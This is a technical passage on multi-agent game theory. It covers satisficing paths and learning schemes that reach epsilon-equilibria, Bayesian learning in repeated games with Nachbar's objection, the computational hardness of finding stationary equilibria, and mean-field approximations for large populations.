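Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game with N players, an epsilon-satisficing path leads from every stationary joint policy to an epsilon-equilibrium, for every ε ≥ 0. The proof relies on the fact that two players who use the same policy are either both satisfied or both unsatisfied. Swapping them changes nothing, so they have the same costs and the same lowest attainable costs.

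1. Pick any player, and form a group of everyone who uses the same policy as that player.
2. If the joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium, stop.
3. If it is not, and the group's members are satisfied, then somebody outside the group is unsatisfied. Let that player copy the group's policy and join it.
4. If the group's members are unsatisfied, let them all copy the policy of some player outside the group. The new group includes the old members, that player and anyone else who already used its policy.
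5. Repeat from step 2 until the group includes everybody. If the joint policy is still not an epsilon-equilibrium, somebody is unsatisfied, so everybody is. All players may then move at once, and they go to any epsilon-equilibrium.

Only unsatisfied players change policy, and each step before the last adds at least one player to the unsatisfied group. The group can grow at most N − 1 times, so the path has at most N steps, including the last.

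Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player example. If one player always shows rock and the other always shows paper, only the first is unsatisfied. The first player switches to paper too. Each could now win every time by showing scissors, so both are unsatisfied and may switch to showing each shape a third of the time.

Until the last step, the players use only policies that some player already had. The proof therefore also works when all players choose from the same restricted set of policies, provided it contains an epsilon-equilibrium.

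### A path in every two-player game

Players in an asymmetric game cannot usually copy one another, so Yongacoglu and colleagues use a different argument for general two-player games. If both players are satisfied, the path is complete, and if neither is, both can switch directly to an equilibrium. In the remaining case, only one player is satisfied.

Sometimes, as in matching pennies, the unsatisfied player has a policy that would leave both players unsatisfied. It adopts that policy, and both players then switch to equilibrium policies.

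If the unsatisfied player has no such policy, the other player stays satisfied for as long as the first is unsatisfied. Suppose the unsatisfied player gradually blends its policy into an exact best reply. Its loss changes continuously from more than ε to zero, so it equals ε for the first time at some blend. The other player was satisfied at every earlier blend and, by continuity, is satisfied at this one too. The two policies therefore form an epsilon-equilibrium, which the unsatisfied player can reach in one step by switching directly to that blend. In the shared network, for example, a user who is always light is satisfied whatever the other does. If the other starts always heavy and ε = 0.4, its loss first equals ε when it is heavy with probability 0.05.

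This argument needs a continuous range of policies and can fail on a grid. Suppose that both players in matching pennies must show heads with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and that ε = 0.5. The grid contains the exact equilibrium, but no satisficing path reaches it from any other start. A player whose opponent shows heads half the time is always satisfied, so it never moves to 1/2 itself. The players also can't move to 1/2 together, because they are never both unsatisfied on this grid.

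The grid 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 has the same number of policies and the same equilibrium, but a path leads to the equilibrium from every start. When neither player is at 1/2, both are unsatisfied and can move to 1/2 together. When only one is at 1/2, that player is unsatisfied, and by moving away it makes the other unsatisfied too. If unsatisfied players choose a policy uniformly at random from this grid, they reach the equilibrium after an average of 15 revisions when both start unsatisfied, and 16.5 when only one does.

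### What a positive epsilon adds

The theorem on symmetric games holds even for ε = 0, but learning players need a positive ε for several reasons.

Random search can reliably hit a target exactly only if there are finitely many policies to try. For any ε > 0, a fine enough finite grid of policies contains an epsilon-equilibrium, even though it may contain no exact equilibrium.

Second, players who learn from experience have to keep trying every action, and in many games this rules out exact best replies. In the shared network example, users who must use the network heavily at least 5% of the time can form a 0.4-equilibrium but not an exact one.

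Third, a player with limited data usually cannot establish that its loss is exactly zero, but it can establish that the loss is clearly below a positive number. In the scheme that Yongacoglu and colleagues propose, a player is satisfied if its estimated loss is at most ε + d, where d is a small allowance for error. Let D be the smallest nonzero distance between ε and any loss that can occur on the grid. If d = D/2, and the estimates of the policy's cost and of the lowest attainable cost are both off by less than D/4, the player always judges correctly whether its loss is at most ε. The estimated loss is then off by less than D/2, so it is below ε + D/2 when the true loss is at most ε, and above ε + D/2 when the true loss exceeds ε and is therefore at least ε + D.

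On the grid 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, the possible losses in matching pennies are 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75. The loss closest to ε = 0.5 is 0, so D is 0.5, and errors below 0.125 are harmless. Finer grids usually contain losses closer to ε, so a player needs more data to tell whether its loss is above or below ε.

### The learning scheme and its test

The full scheme again uses exploration phases. Each player picks a policy from a common grid. Every policy in the grid gives every action a positive probability, so the players need no separate experiments. During a phase, each player estimates Q* by Q-learning and its own policy's cost by a similar running average. At the end of the phase, it keeps its policy if the policy passes the test. Otherwise, it picks a policy from the grid at random with a fixed positive probability, and follows a chosen update rule the rest of the time.

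The guarantee covers symmetric games in which the players can move the game from any state to any other. The grid must contain an epsilon-equilibrium, and each player's allowance d must be positive but less than D. For any ψ > 0, if the phases are long enough, the joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ψ in every sufficiently late phase. The proof relies on the existence of paths to an epsilon-equilibrium. With perfect estimates, the random choices give the players some minimum chance of following such a path, and they stay at the epsilon-equilibrium once they reach it. Long phases make mistaken verdicts rare but not impossible, so with phases of a fixed length the players may occasionally leave an epsilon-equilibrium and have to find one again. The theorem gives no bound on how many phases they need to reach one.

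Yongacoglu and colleagues tried the scheme on a game with two players, two actions, two states and β = 0.8. In the first state, the players gain by choosing the same action, and they stay there with probability 0.8 if they match and 0.2 if they don't. The second state is a prisoner's dilemma. The players return to the first state with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.25 otherwise. The grid consisted of probabilities in steps of 0.01, adjusted so that no action became too rare. Unsatisfied players usually took a small step towards a best reply.

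There were 250 trials, each with 50 phases of 50,000 stages, or 2.5 million stages in all. With ε = 2, the share of trials at an epsilon-equilibrium rose as follows:

| Phase | Share of trials at an epsilon-equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 35.6% |
| 25 | 72.8% |
| 40 | 86.0% |
| 50 | 91.2% |

This ε is large. At β = 0.8 it allows a normalised loss of 0.4 per stage. A player within 2 of the best reply got a little over 80% of its best possible return from the second state and over 85% from the first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that players with very little information can find a rough equilibrium of a small game. It is weaker evidence about precise equilibria or games with many states, where the grid would be far larger.

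### More than two players

The two-player argument fails with three players, because a change by one unsatisfied player may make one satisfied player unsatisfied but not another. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* avoids this problem for exact best replies in finite one-state games. In every such n-player game, a satisficing path of at most n steps leads from any start to an exact equilibrium. This result covers stationary policies in repeated games, since their normalised costs are the same as in the one-stage game.

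The construction first increases the number of unsatisfied players. At each step, the unsatisfied players change their strategies so that they all remain unsatisfied and at least one satisfied player joins them. If this continues until nobody is satisfied, all players move to an equilibrium. If it stops earlier, the construction keeps the remaining satisfied players' strategies fixed. The others then face a smaller game, which also has an equilibrium. The paper proves that they can get arbitrarily close to that equilibrium while all of them are still unsatisfied. The satisfied players stay satisfied during this approach, since otherwise the construction would not have stopped, and by continuity they are also satisfied at the limit. The limit is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game.

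The paper leaves open whether its result extends to positive ε, or to games with several states and three or more players. When ε is positive, more players are satisfied and it is harder to make them unsatisfied, but the set of ε-equilibria is also larger. The proof relies on each player's expected payoff being linear in its own strategy, which is not generally true with several states.

Restricting the policies available to players can also remove satisficing paths to equilibrium. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives an example with two players who cannot randomise and have three actions each. The game has a single deterministic equilibrium, but no satisficing path leads to it from four of the nine action pairs.

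Even when a path exists, the players still need some way to find it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic revision process can lead to equilibrium in every game if each player's rule ignores the others' payoffs. The 2024 theorem does not contradict this, because constructing its paths takes knowledge of the whole game and the players' strategies can jump. Random search needs no such knowledge, but it may take a very long time.

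### Choosing among equilibria with one bit

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) uses limited communication among players to search for the epsilon-equilibrium with the highest social welfare, rather than just any epsilon-equilibrium. Social welfare is a weighted sum of increasing functions of the players' payoffs. Each player i has its own tolerance ε_i, and all policies are deterministic and stationary.

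The players try out joint policies uniformly at random. After estimating its payoff and its best possible payoff, each player broadcasts one bit, "content" or "discontent". A player whose loss exceeds its tolerance always signals discontent. A player within its tolerance signals content with a probability that rises with its payoff. The authors choose these probabilities so that, when the joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium with welfare W, everybody signals content with probability

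ξ^(C − W),

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and C is a constant at least as large as any possible W. For any other joint policy, this probability is zero. With ξ = 1/2, an epsilon-equilibrium whose welfare is higher by 3 gets unanimous approval eight times as often. The players count these approvals, and eventually commit to the joint policy that has received the most.

Under mild conditions, the total expected shortfall in welfare relative to the best epsilon-equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors. This result doesn't require symmetry or a potential function. But the tolerances must be large enough for a deterministic epsilon-equilibrium to exist, and in matching pennies at least one player's tolerance must be so large that every policy meets it. The players also have to sample the whole set of deterministic joint policies, which contains more than a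 million policies with just two players, two actions and ten states.

Kiremitci and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Yang and Wu, whose procedure favours equilibria that are good for the worst-off player. It applies only to games with one state.

### Players who form beliefs about each other

All of these players search for better policies without trying to work out what the others are doing. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), the players of an infinitely repeated game instead know their own payoffs and hold beliefs about which policies the others are using, including policies with memory. Each player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a policy that is optimal given those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the policies actually in use, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and play comes to resemble equilibrium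 play of the repeated game.

Compatibility means that no player rules out anything that can actually happen. This holds if each player gives some positive probability w to the others' true policies. When the opponent's policy is deterministic, this leads to good predictions, because the player's initial beliefs give the opponent's actual sequence of actions a probability of at least w, however long the game goes on. Each time the player gives probability 0.9 or less to the action the opponent then takes, the probability of the sequence so far is multiplied by 0.9 or less. With w = 0.01, this can happen at most 43 times, because 0.9^44 is below 0.01. At all other stages, the player correctly predicts the opponent's action with more than 90% confidence.

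The players need not learn what would happen off the path of play. In the prisoner's dilemma where always cooperating is a 0.1-equilibrium, suppose that both players always cooperate and each wrongly believes that the other would respond to a defection by defecting forever. Cooperating is optimal given these beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts them. Play is the same as in the exact equilibrium in which both players would carry out the threat.

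### Nachbar's objection

It is hard to explain why each player's beliefs would include the other player's actual policy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that no belief lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. For any method of forecasting the next action, some opponent's policy always takes an action that the forecast rates as no more likely than the alternative, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 at every stage. The other player's optimal policy therefore has to be among the policies that each player can learn to predict.

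Nachbar asks whether this can happen without assuming some form of equilibrium from the start. Suppose each player has a set of "conventional" policies, such as those that depend only on the last ten stages or those that a finite computer program can carry out. The sets should be neutral. Among other things, they should not depend on the payoffs, they should treat the two players alike, and if they include a policy, they should also include the one obtained by relabelling its actions. We want each player to be able to learn to predict any conventional policy and also to have a conventional policy that is optimal given its beliefs.

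In matching pennies they cannot both hold. Suppose that some deterministic conventional policy s is optimal for the first player.

1. The second player has a policy s' that beats s at every stage by always showing the other side of the coin. It is a simple variant of s, so by neutrality it is conventional.
2. If the second player used s', the first player would by assumption learn to predict it.
3. A player who can predict the other's coin can win. But s loses to s' at every stage, so s cannot be optimal for a player who would learn to predict s'.

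Randomising does not avoid the problem. If a randomised policy is optimal, every deterministic policy it might turn out to follow is also optimal, and neutrality requires at least one of these to be conventional. Nachbar proves that the same conflict arises at any discount factor in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes (a game like that of the two drivers). It also arises in every game without a weakly dominant action if the players are impatient enough.

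Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Suppose each player believes the other shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability. The optimal policy is to count the other's past choices and respond to the more frequent one. Each player's policy then depends on the whole history, which the other had ruled out. Both players' forecasts approach one half, even though past play completely determines each choice. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) states the general result that each player chooses a policy its opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the impossibility to a wider range of beliefs.

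Nachbar's objection shows that caution and optimisation alone do not guarantee that the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds. It does not refute the theorem, and Nachbar does not claim that learning must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much, because convergence to equilibrium requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, not every conventional policy. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

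Another response is to give up exact optimisation and fixed beliefs. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the others' policies and plays an epsilon-best reply to it. The player regularly tests the hypothesis against recent play and replaces it when it fails. The player need not have considered the true policies at the start, because a rejected hypothesis can be replaced by any other. This resembles satisficing, except that players randomly revise their beliefs instead of their policies.

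## How hard epsilon-equilibria are to compute

Players who search at random may need a very long time to find an ε-equilibrium. A computer with the full description of a finite game can search more systematically. Some games, however, have no exact stationary equilibrium with only rational probabilities, and no known algorithm quickly finds even approximate ones in every game.

### Equilibria that fractions cannot describe

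Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose payoffs and transition probabilities are all rational, but whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. The players take turns in a cycle, with β = 1/2. The active player either passes the turn on, in which case everyone's payoff is zero, or stops the game. In one version, with payoffs scaled to whole numbers, a player who stops gets 7, the previous player in the cycle gets 466, and the next player loses 680.

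Suppose each player passes with probability x. After a pass, the next player may stop, which is worth 466/2 = 233 to the player who passed. If the next player passes and the third stops, the first loses 680/4 = 170. If both pass, the first player gets another turn, with payoffs now discounted by 1/8. A player randomises only if stopping and passing are worth the same:

7 = 233(1 − x) − 170x(1 − x) + 7x²/8.

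The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = (1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.9185. If all three players use exactly 0.9185, no player can gain more than 0.0002 by deviating, so allowing a tiny ε makes the equilibrium easy to write down.

A two-player game in which players take turns always has an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities. If a player mixes its optimal actions in a state, its own payoff doesn't change, but the other player's payoff can take any value between the lowest and highest that those actions give. An algorithm can therefore search only for the payoffs, then recover the probabilities by linear programming. With three players, each player's mixture has to produce the right payoffs for both other players at once.

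Hansen and Nie also show that exact equilibria of four-player games can be used to determine whether √a_1 + … + √a_n exceeds a whole number t. The fourth player chooses between a fixed payoff and a lottery over three-player games like the one above, and the lottery is worth more exactly when the sum exceeds t. It is a long-standing open problem whether this comparison is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Finding an ε-equilibrium doesn't require the comparison, because the fourth player may choose either option when their values are nearly equal.

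*FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) proves that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a general finite discounted game is FIXP-complete. This means it is as hard as finding an exact fixed point of any function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

### Checking and finding

Checking an ε-equilibrium is much easier than finding one. Checking a stationary joint policy means solving one Markov decision process per player, which linear programming can do in time polynomial in the size of the game. With 100 states and two actions per state, a player has 2^100 deterministic stationary policies, but the check needs only a table of 200 action values for that player.

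Finding an equilibrium is harder because each player's decision process depends on the other players' policies. But Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the problem is probably not NP-hard. A stationary equilibrium always exists, so if the problem were NP-hard, an ε-equilibrium of a suitable game could serve as a short proof of any "no" answer to an NP problem. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

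The class PPAD does fit, and its standard problem is called End of the Line. In this problem, one-way links join 2^n points, with at most one link into each point and at most one out. A short program computes any point's neighbours. We know one point that has a link out but none in, and we have to find another point with exactly one link. Another must exist because the path from the known point cannot loop back on itself and so has to end. But the path may pass through exponentially many points first, and nobody knows a method that always avoids this. PPAD contains every problem that we can translate efficiently into End of the Line. The hardest problems in PPAD are called PPAD-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in the class.

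To translate the search for an equilibrium, let g_i(x, b) be the amount player i would save by choosing b in state x now and then returning to its policy, or zero if it would save nothing. Now replace each probability π_i(b | x) with

(π_i(b | x) + g_i(x, b)) / (1 + Σ g_i(x, b')), summed over actions b'.

If the map leaves the policies unchanged but some saving in state x is positive, then every action player i uses in x costs less than the player's average cost there, which is impossible. The fixed points are therefore exactly the stationary equilibria, and policies that the map barely moves are ε-equilibria. A standard construction divides the set of policies into small cells and links them into paths that end near such policies.

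*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) uses this map in one of its two proofs that the problem is in PPAD. It assumes that 1/ε and 1/(1 − β) grow at most polynomially with the size of the game. Deng and colleagues also state the result for exponentially small ε, using the gain from choosing b on every visit to x. Jin and colleagues could not verify the step in which Deng and colleagues go from policies that are nearly fixed points to ε-equilibria.

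### Two players who take turns

When players move simultaneously, the problem is PPAD-hard because a game with one state and β = 0 is an ordinary one-stage game, for which finding an equilibrium is already PPAD-hard. This argument doesn't work when players take turns, since only one player has a choice in a one-state game. Jin and colleagues nevertheless proved that stationary equilibria of turn-based games are PPAD-hard to find when there are many players. Daskalakis and colleagues proved the same for two players with β = 1/2 and an unspecified constant ε. If losses need to be small only on average over starting states, their proof requires either an ε that shrinks as the number of states grows or an unproved conjecture.

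Hansen and Nie give an explicit threshold. With two players who alternate, two actions each, β = 1/2 and normalised payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below

(3 − 2√2)/288 ≈ 0.0006.

The hardness proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits that may contain loops. The task is to label each node 0, 1 or "undefined" so that the labels satisfy every gate. A NOT gate reverses its input, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a 0 or 1 to two outputs, and if its input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

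Each node becomes a state in which one player chooses action 0 or 1. The node's label is 0 if the probability of action 1 is at most about 0.049, 1 if it is at least about 0.931, and undefined in between. For a NOT gate, action 1 in the output state leads to a fixed payoff, say 0.6, after which nobody receives anything. Action 0 leads to the input state, where the player who chose it gets 1 if the other player chooses action 1.

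In normalised terms, the fixed payoff is worth 0.6/4 = 0.15. Moving to the input state is worth a quarter of the other player's probability of action 1, plus at most 1/12 from later stages. The total is below 0.096 if the input is 0 and above 0.232 if it is 1, so the player's better action is always the opposite of the input. The wrong action loses at least 0.05, so a player whose loss is below 0.0006 chooses it less than 2% of the time, and the output gets the correct label.

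OR gates set the threshold because moving on from an OR gate's output state leads to one of two input states at random. A single input of 1 is therefore worth only half as much, which leaves less room for error. Every joint policy is a 1-equilibrium on this scale, so the problem becomes easy somewhere between 0.0006 and 1. Hansen and Nie leave open how far the threshold can rise.

### Using the date or a shared random device

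The problem can become much easier if policies may depend on the date, or if they may also use a shared random device. The table assumes a fixed discount factor and an ε that shrinks at most polynomially as the game grows:

| How players choose | Stationary policies | Markov policies that use the date |
|---|---|---|
| Independently and simultaneously | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Independently, in turn | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
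| With a shared random device | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |

Letting strategies depend on the date makes ε-equilibria easier to compute, because an algorithm can solve a long but finite version of the game backwards and leave later play arbitrary. In a turn-based game, each step only requires finding the active player's best action in each state. In Hansen and Nie's games, stages from T onwards contribute at most (1/2)^T to a normalised payoff, so 11 stages are enough for ε = 0.0005. Solving these stages backwards quickly gives a date-dependent ε-equilibrium, although finding a stationary one for the same ε is PPAD-hard. If players move simultaneously and independently, every step again requires finding an equilibrium of a one-stage game.

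A shared device removes this difficulty when policies can use the date. The goal is then a weak correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the device. Computer scientists call this a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In a one-stage game, the conditions are linear in the probabilities of joint actions, so linear programming finds a solution. With β = 0.9, stage costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a game with 100 states needs 44 stages and so 4,400 linear programs, one for each state at each stage. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm for learning such policies in an unknown game. The number of trial runs it needs depends on the size of the largest action set of any player, not on the number of joint actions.

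The device does not help with stationary policies. In a turn-based game, only one player acts at a time, so there is nothing to correlate and Hansen and Nie's hardness result still applies. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the problem is also hard when correlation matters. In their two-player games, one player controls all the transitions, but both affect payoffs. With β = 1/16 and payoffs normalised to between 0 and 1, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/65,536.

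Farina and colleagues add that the problem becomes easy in these games if the device instead draws a complete stationary policy for each player at the start. The controlling player's payoff is linear in its occupation measure, and once that measure is fixed, the other player's payoff is linear in its own policy. Both players can therefore use standard algorithms that adjust their policies over many rounds, until neither would have done much better with any single policy. The device then picks one of these rounds at random and gives each player its policy from that round. A single draw can coordinate behaviour across states and visits, which independent draws at each stage cannot.

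### Opposed or shared interests

Zero-sum games are easier because every equilibrium gives the same costs, and these costs are the fixed point of a contraction. Shapley's method starts with a guess for the value of each state, solves a one-stage zero-sum game in each state by linear programming, and uses the results as the next guess. If stage costs lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is midway between the extremes, k rounds followed by optimal play in the resulting one-stage games give losses of at most

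2β^(k+1)/(1 − β)².

For ε = 0.1, this takes 72 rounds at β = 0.9 and 1,214 at β = 0.99.

The method becomes slow when β is extremely close to 1. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that approximate values still have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, even when 1 − β is doubly exponentially small. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for that range is a major open problem, even for turn-based games. Computing exact optimal policies is also hard in zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, because it too can involve comparing sums of square roots.

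Equilibria of teams are also easy to compute, because a single controller can choose everybody's actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a running time polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players, and twenty players with two actions each have more than a million. Jin and colleagues add a class of turn-based games in which each player receives payoffs in only one state, which it controls, and all payoffs have the same sign. Approximate best replies reach a deterministic ε-equilibrium of these games in polynomial time.

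### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

For general games, Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, turn the search for a stationary equilibrium into a minimisation problem. In terms of costs, the variables are a stationary joint policy π and a number v_i(x) for each player and state. The constraints are

v_i(x) ≤ C_i(x, b) + β Σ M_i(x' | x, b) v_i(x') for every player i, state x and action b,

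where C_i and M_i are player i's expected stage costs and transition probabilities against the others' policies. The objective, g, is the sum over all players and states of

c_i(x, π) + β Σ P(x' | x, π) v_i(x') − v_i(x).

Each term is an average of the gaps in the constraints, so it is never negative. The objective is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium and the numbers v_i(x) are its costs.

A point with a small positive objective also gives an ε-equilibrium, with

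ε ≤ g/(1 − β).

This holds because no single term exceeds g and the terms add up over the stages in the same way as one-stage losses, so a player's actual cost exceeds v_i by at most g/(1 − β). The constraints keep v_i at or below player i's lowest attainable costs, so the player's loss is no larger. The bound applies to unnormalised costs. Filar and colleagues note that it has no counterpart for long-run average payoffs, where the objective can be small without an equilibrium nearby.

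For example, suppose both users of the shared network choose heavy use with probability 0.05, and each v_i(x) is the user's lowest attainable cost. With two users and two states, there are four terms of 0.04 each, so g = 0.16 and the bound is 1.6. The proof also works with the largest term in place of g, which gives a bound of 0.4, exactly each user's loss.

Conversely, every stationary ε-equilibrium corresponds to a point with an objective of at most NSε, where N is the number of players and S the number of states. If each v_i(x) is again set to the lowest attainable cost, each term is at most the player's total loss from that state, which is at most ε.

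Minimising g is hard because the problem multiplies unknown probabilities by each other and by unknown costs, so a solver can get stuck at a local minimum where g is still large. In Hansen and Nie's games, where β = 1/2, the bound on the normalised loss equals g. A solver that always brought g below 0.0005 in polynomial time would therefore solve every problem in PPAD.

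## When an approximate equilibrium is a useful answer

Even if exact equilibria were easy to compute, it would still make sense to accept approximate ones, because the model may contain errors, the players may be too numerous to model individually, or a player may gain too little from changing its policy to justify the change.

### Errors in the model

Players rarely know the exact costs and transition probabilities of their game. Suppose they estimate these from data and find an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. If each player's normalised cost under every joint policy differs by at most D between the two games, then this equilibrium is a 2D-equilibrium of the true game, by the comparison of nearby games. Each player's normalised cost at the equilibrium, computed in the estimated game, is also within D of its true value.

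To bound D, let stage costs lie between 0 and 1 in both games and differ by at most γ. Let h be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. The steps used earlier to compare nearby games give D ≤ (1 − β)γ + βh + βD, so no player's normalised loss exceeds

2γ + 2βh/(1 − β).

The effect of an error in transitions grows as players become more patient, because one wrong transition can affect every later stage. Errors in stage costs are not amplified in this way, because the normalised cost is an average over stages.

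A one-player example comes close to this bound. At each stage, the player runs a machine in mode A or mode B until it breaks down, after which every stage costs 1. In truth, A costs 0.02 per stage and breaks the machine with probability 0.01, while B costs nothing and is perfectly safe. The player's estimates give both modes a cost of 0.01 and a breakdown probability of 0.005, so γ = 0.01 and h = 0.005. Always using A is optimal in the estimated game. Its true normalised loss is

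(0.02(1 − β) + 0.01β)/(1 − 0.99β).

| β | Bound on the loss | True loss from always using A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.101 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.176 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.508 |
| 0.999 | 10.01 | 0.911 |

A normalised loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless from β = 0.99 on. The last column shows that the same small errors also cause a far larger actual loss for a patient player, so the looseness of the bound is only part of the problem.

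More data reduce the error in estimated transition probabilities, but slowly. If there are two possible next states, the observed frequency of either one after n observations has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), so getting two standard errors down to 0.005 takes 40,000 observations of each joint action in each state. If β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, h has to be 11 times smaller to keep the transition term at 0.09, which takes 121 times as many observations, or about 4.8 million.

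Only some joint actions need such accurate estimates, because the comparison uses only the costs of the equilibrium itself and of deviations by a single player. With twenty players, two actions each and a deterministic equilibrium, these are 21 of the more than a million joint actions per state. Errors in the estimates for the rest do not affect the comparison.

The guarantee requires the model to have the right structure. If it leaves out a player, an action or a relevant part of the state, the errors need not be small. The finite grids of Saldi and colleagues are safer here, since the analyst introduces the error deliberately and can shrink it. The players must also solve the same estimated game and pick the same equilibrium. If the two drivers choosing a side of the road each solve their own model, one may pick the equilibrium where both go left while the other picks the one where both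 go right. Each then has a cost of 3 per stage, although either could have reduced it to 2 by switching sides.

### Replying to a population

With many players, even an accurate model may be too large to solve. If each of 100 players has its own state with two possible values, the whole game has 2^100 states. A *mean-field game* avoids this by assuming that the players are alike and affect one another only through the population distribution, the share of players in each state. For example, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes an epidemic model in which a healthy person's risk of infection depends on how much they socialise and on the share of people infected, but not on who those people are.

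The method works as follows.

1. Fix a sequence of population distributions μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, …, one for each stage.
2. Find one player's best reply to this sequence. The player is too small to influence the population, so it faces a one-player problem in which costs and transitions depend on the date.
3. Calculate the sequence of distributions that would result if everybody used this policy.
4. If the result is the sequence from step 1, the policy and the sequence form a *mean-field equilibrium*. Otherwise, try another sequence.
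5. In the real game, let each of the N players use the equilibrium policy.

In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a sequence satisfying step 4 exists under mild continuity conditions. They note that the limiting model is not strictly a game, since it has only one decision-maker and a condition on the distribution of its state.

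For example, suppose many drivers decide at each stage which of two roads to take at the next. At each stage, a driver on road 1 has a loss equal to the share of drivers on that road, and a driver on road 2 has a loss of 0.6. If 60% of drivers are always on road 1, the loss is 0.6 on both roads, so every policy is a best reply. But most policies would not keep the share at 60% if all drivers followed them. Suppose instead that 60% of drivers start on road 1, and that all drivers leave road 1 with probability 0.04 and road 2 with probability 0.06 at each stage. The share then stays at 60%, because equal numbers switch in each direction (0.6 × 0.04 = 0.4 × 0.06), so this policy is a mean-field equilibrium.

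### From an infinite population to N players

The main theorem of Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2018) concerns step 5. For every ε > 0 there is a number N(ε) such that, in a game with at least N(ε) players who all use the mean-field policy, no player can lower its discounted cost by more than ε by switching to another policy that depends only on its own state and the date. Costs are averages over starting states, which the players draw independently from μ_0. The theorem gives no formula for N(ε).

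The theorem assumes that action sets are compact and that costs and transitions vary continuously with a player's state and action and with the population distribution. Small changes in the distribution must have small effects across all states and actions at once, and the equilibrium policy must vary continuously with the player's own state. Costs may be unbounded if they grow slowly enough relative to discounting. When each player has finitely many states and actions, the only remaining condition is continuity in the population distribution.

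The proof works forward in time. Given everyone's current state, the players' next states are independent, so chance fluctuations in the share of players in each state average out as N grows. By continuity, small errors at one stage stay small at the next. A single deviating player makes up only 1/N of the population, so the distribution still stays close to μ_t at each stage t. Because of discounting, distant stages add little to the total cost. The costs of both the mean-field policy and any deviation therefore approach their costs against the fixed sequence, where the mean-field policy is optimal.

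This also explains why a player may need to know only its own state. In the limit, a player can work out the population distribution from the date, so observing the distribution adds no information. The best policy based on the player's own state and the date is then optimal among all policies. If the distribution is constant, as in the drivers' game, the player doesn't need the date either.

With finitely many drivers, the share on road 1 fluctuates, and information about it is worth something. A driver on road 1 also adds to the congestion there, which raises the expected cost of that road to 0.6 + 0.4/N. For β = 0.9, the average normalised losses from the mean-field policy are about:

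| Number of drivers | Loss if deviations use only the driver's own road | Loss if deviations also use the share on road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 |

In the middle column, the best deviation is always to take road 2, and the gain shrinks like 1/N. In the last column, a driver takes road 1 only when it is unusually empty. Other drivers seldom change roads, so an empty road tends to stay empty for a while. This gain shrinks like 1/√N, as random fluctuations do.

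The theorem does not cover deviations of the second kind, but its proof extends to them when there are finitely many states and actions. When the population barely departs from its predicted path, the other players' states act like an irrelevant random signal, and a player who already has an optimal policy cannot gain by responding to such a signal.

The starting distribution matters more. Suppose all the drivers start on road 1 but use the same mean-field policy, which was computed for a 60% start. They leave road 1 slowly, and a driver who moved to road 2 at once would save about 0.145, no matter how many drivers there are.

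Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines with the rate of 1/√N for a general class of continuous-time games. They note that most such results bound only the average gain from deviating, so players with unusual starting states could still gain a lot. Their own bounds hold for every player at every starting state or, under weaker conditions, at all starting states within a range that widens as N grows. They prove these bounds for one-period and continuous-time games, but not for the discrete-time discounted games discussed here.

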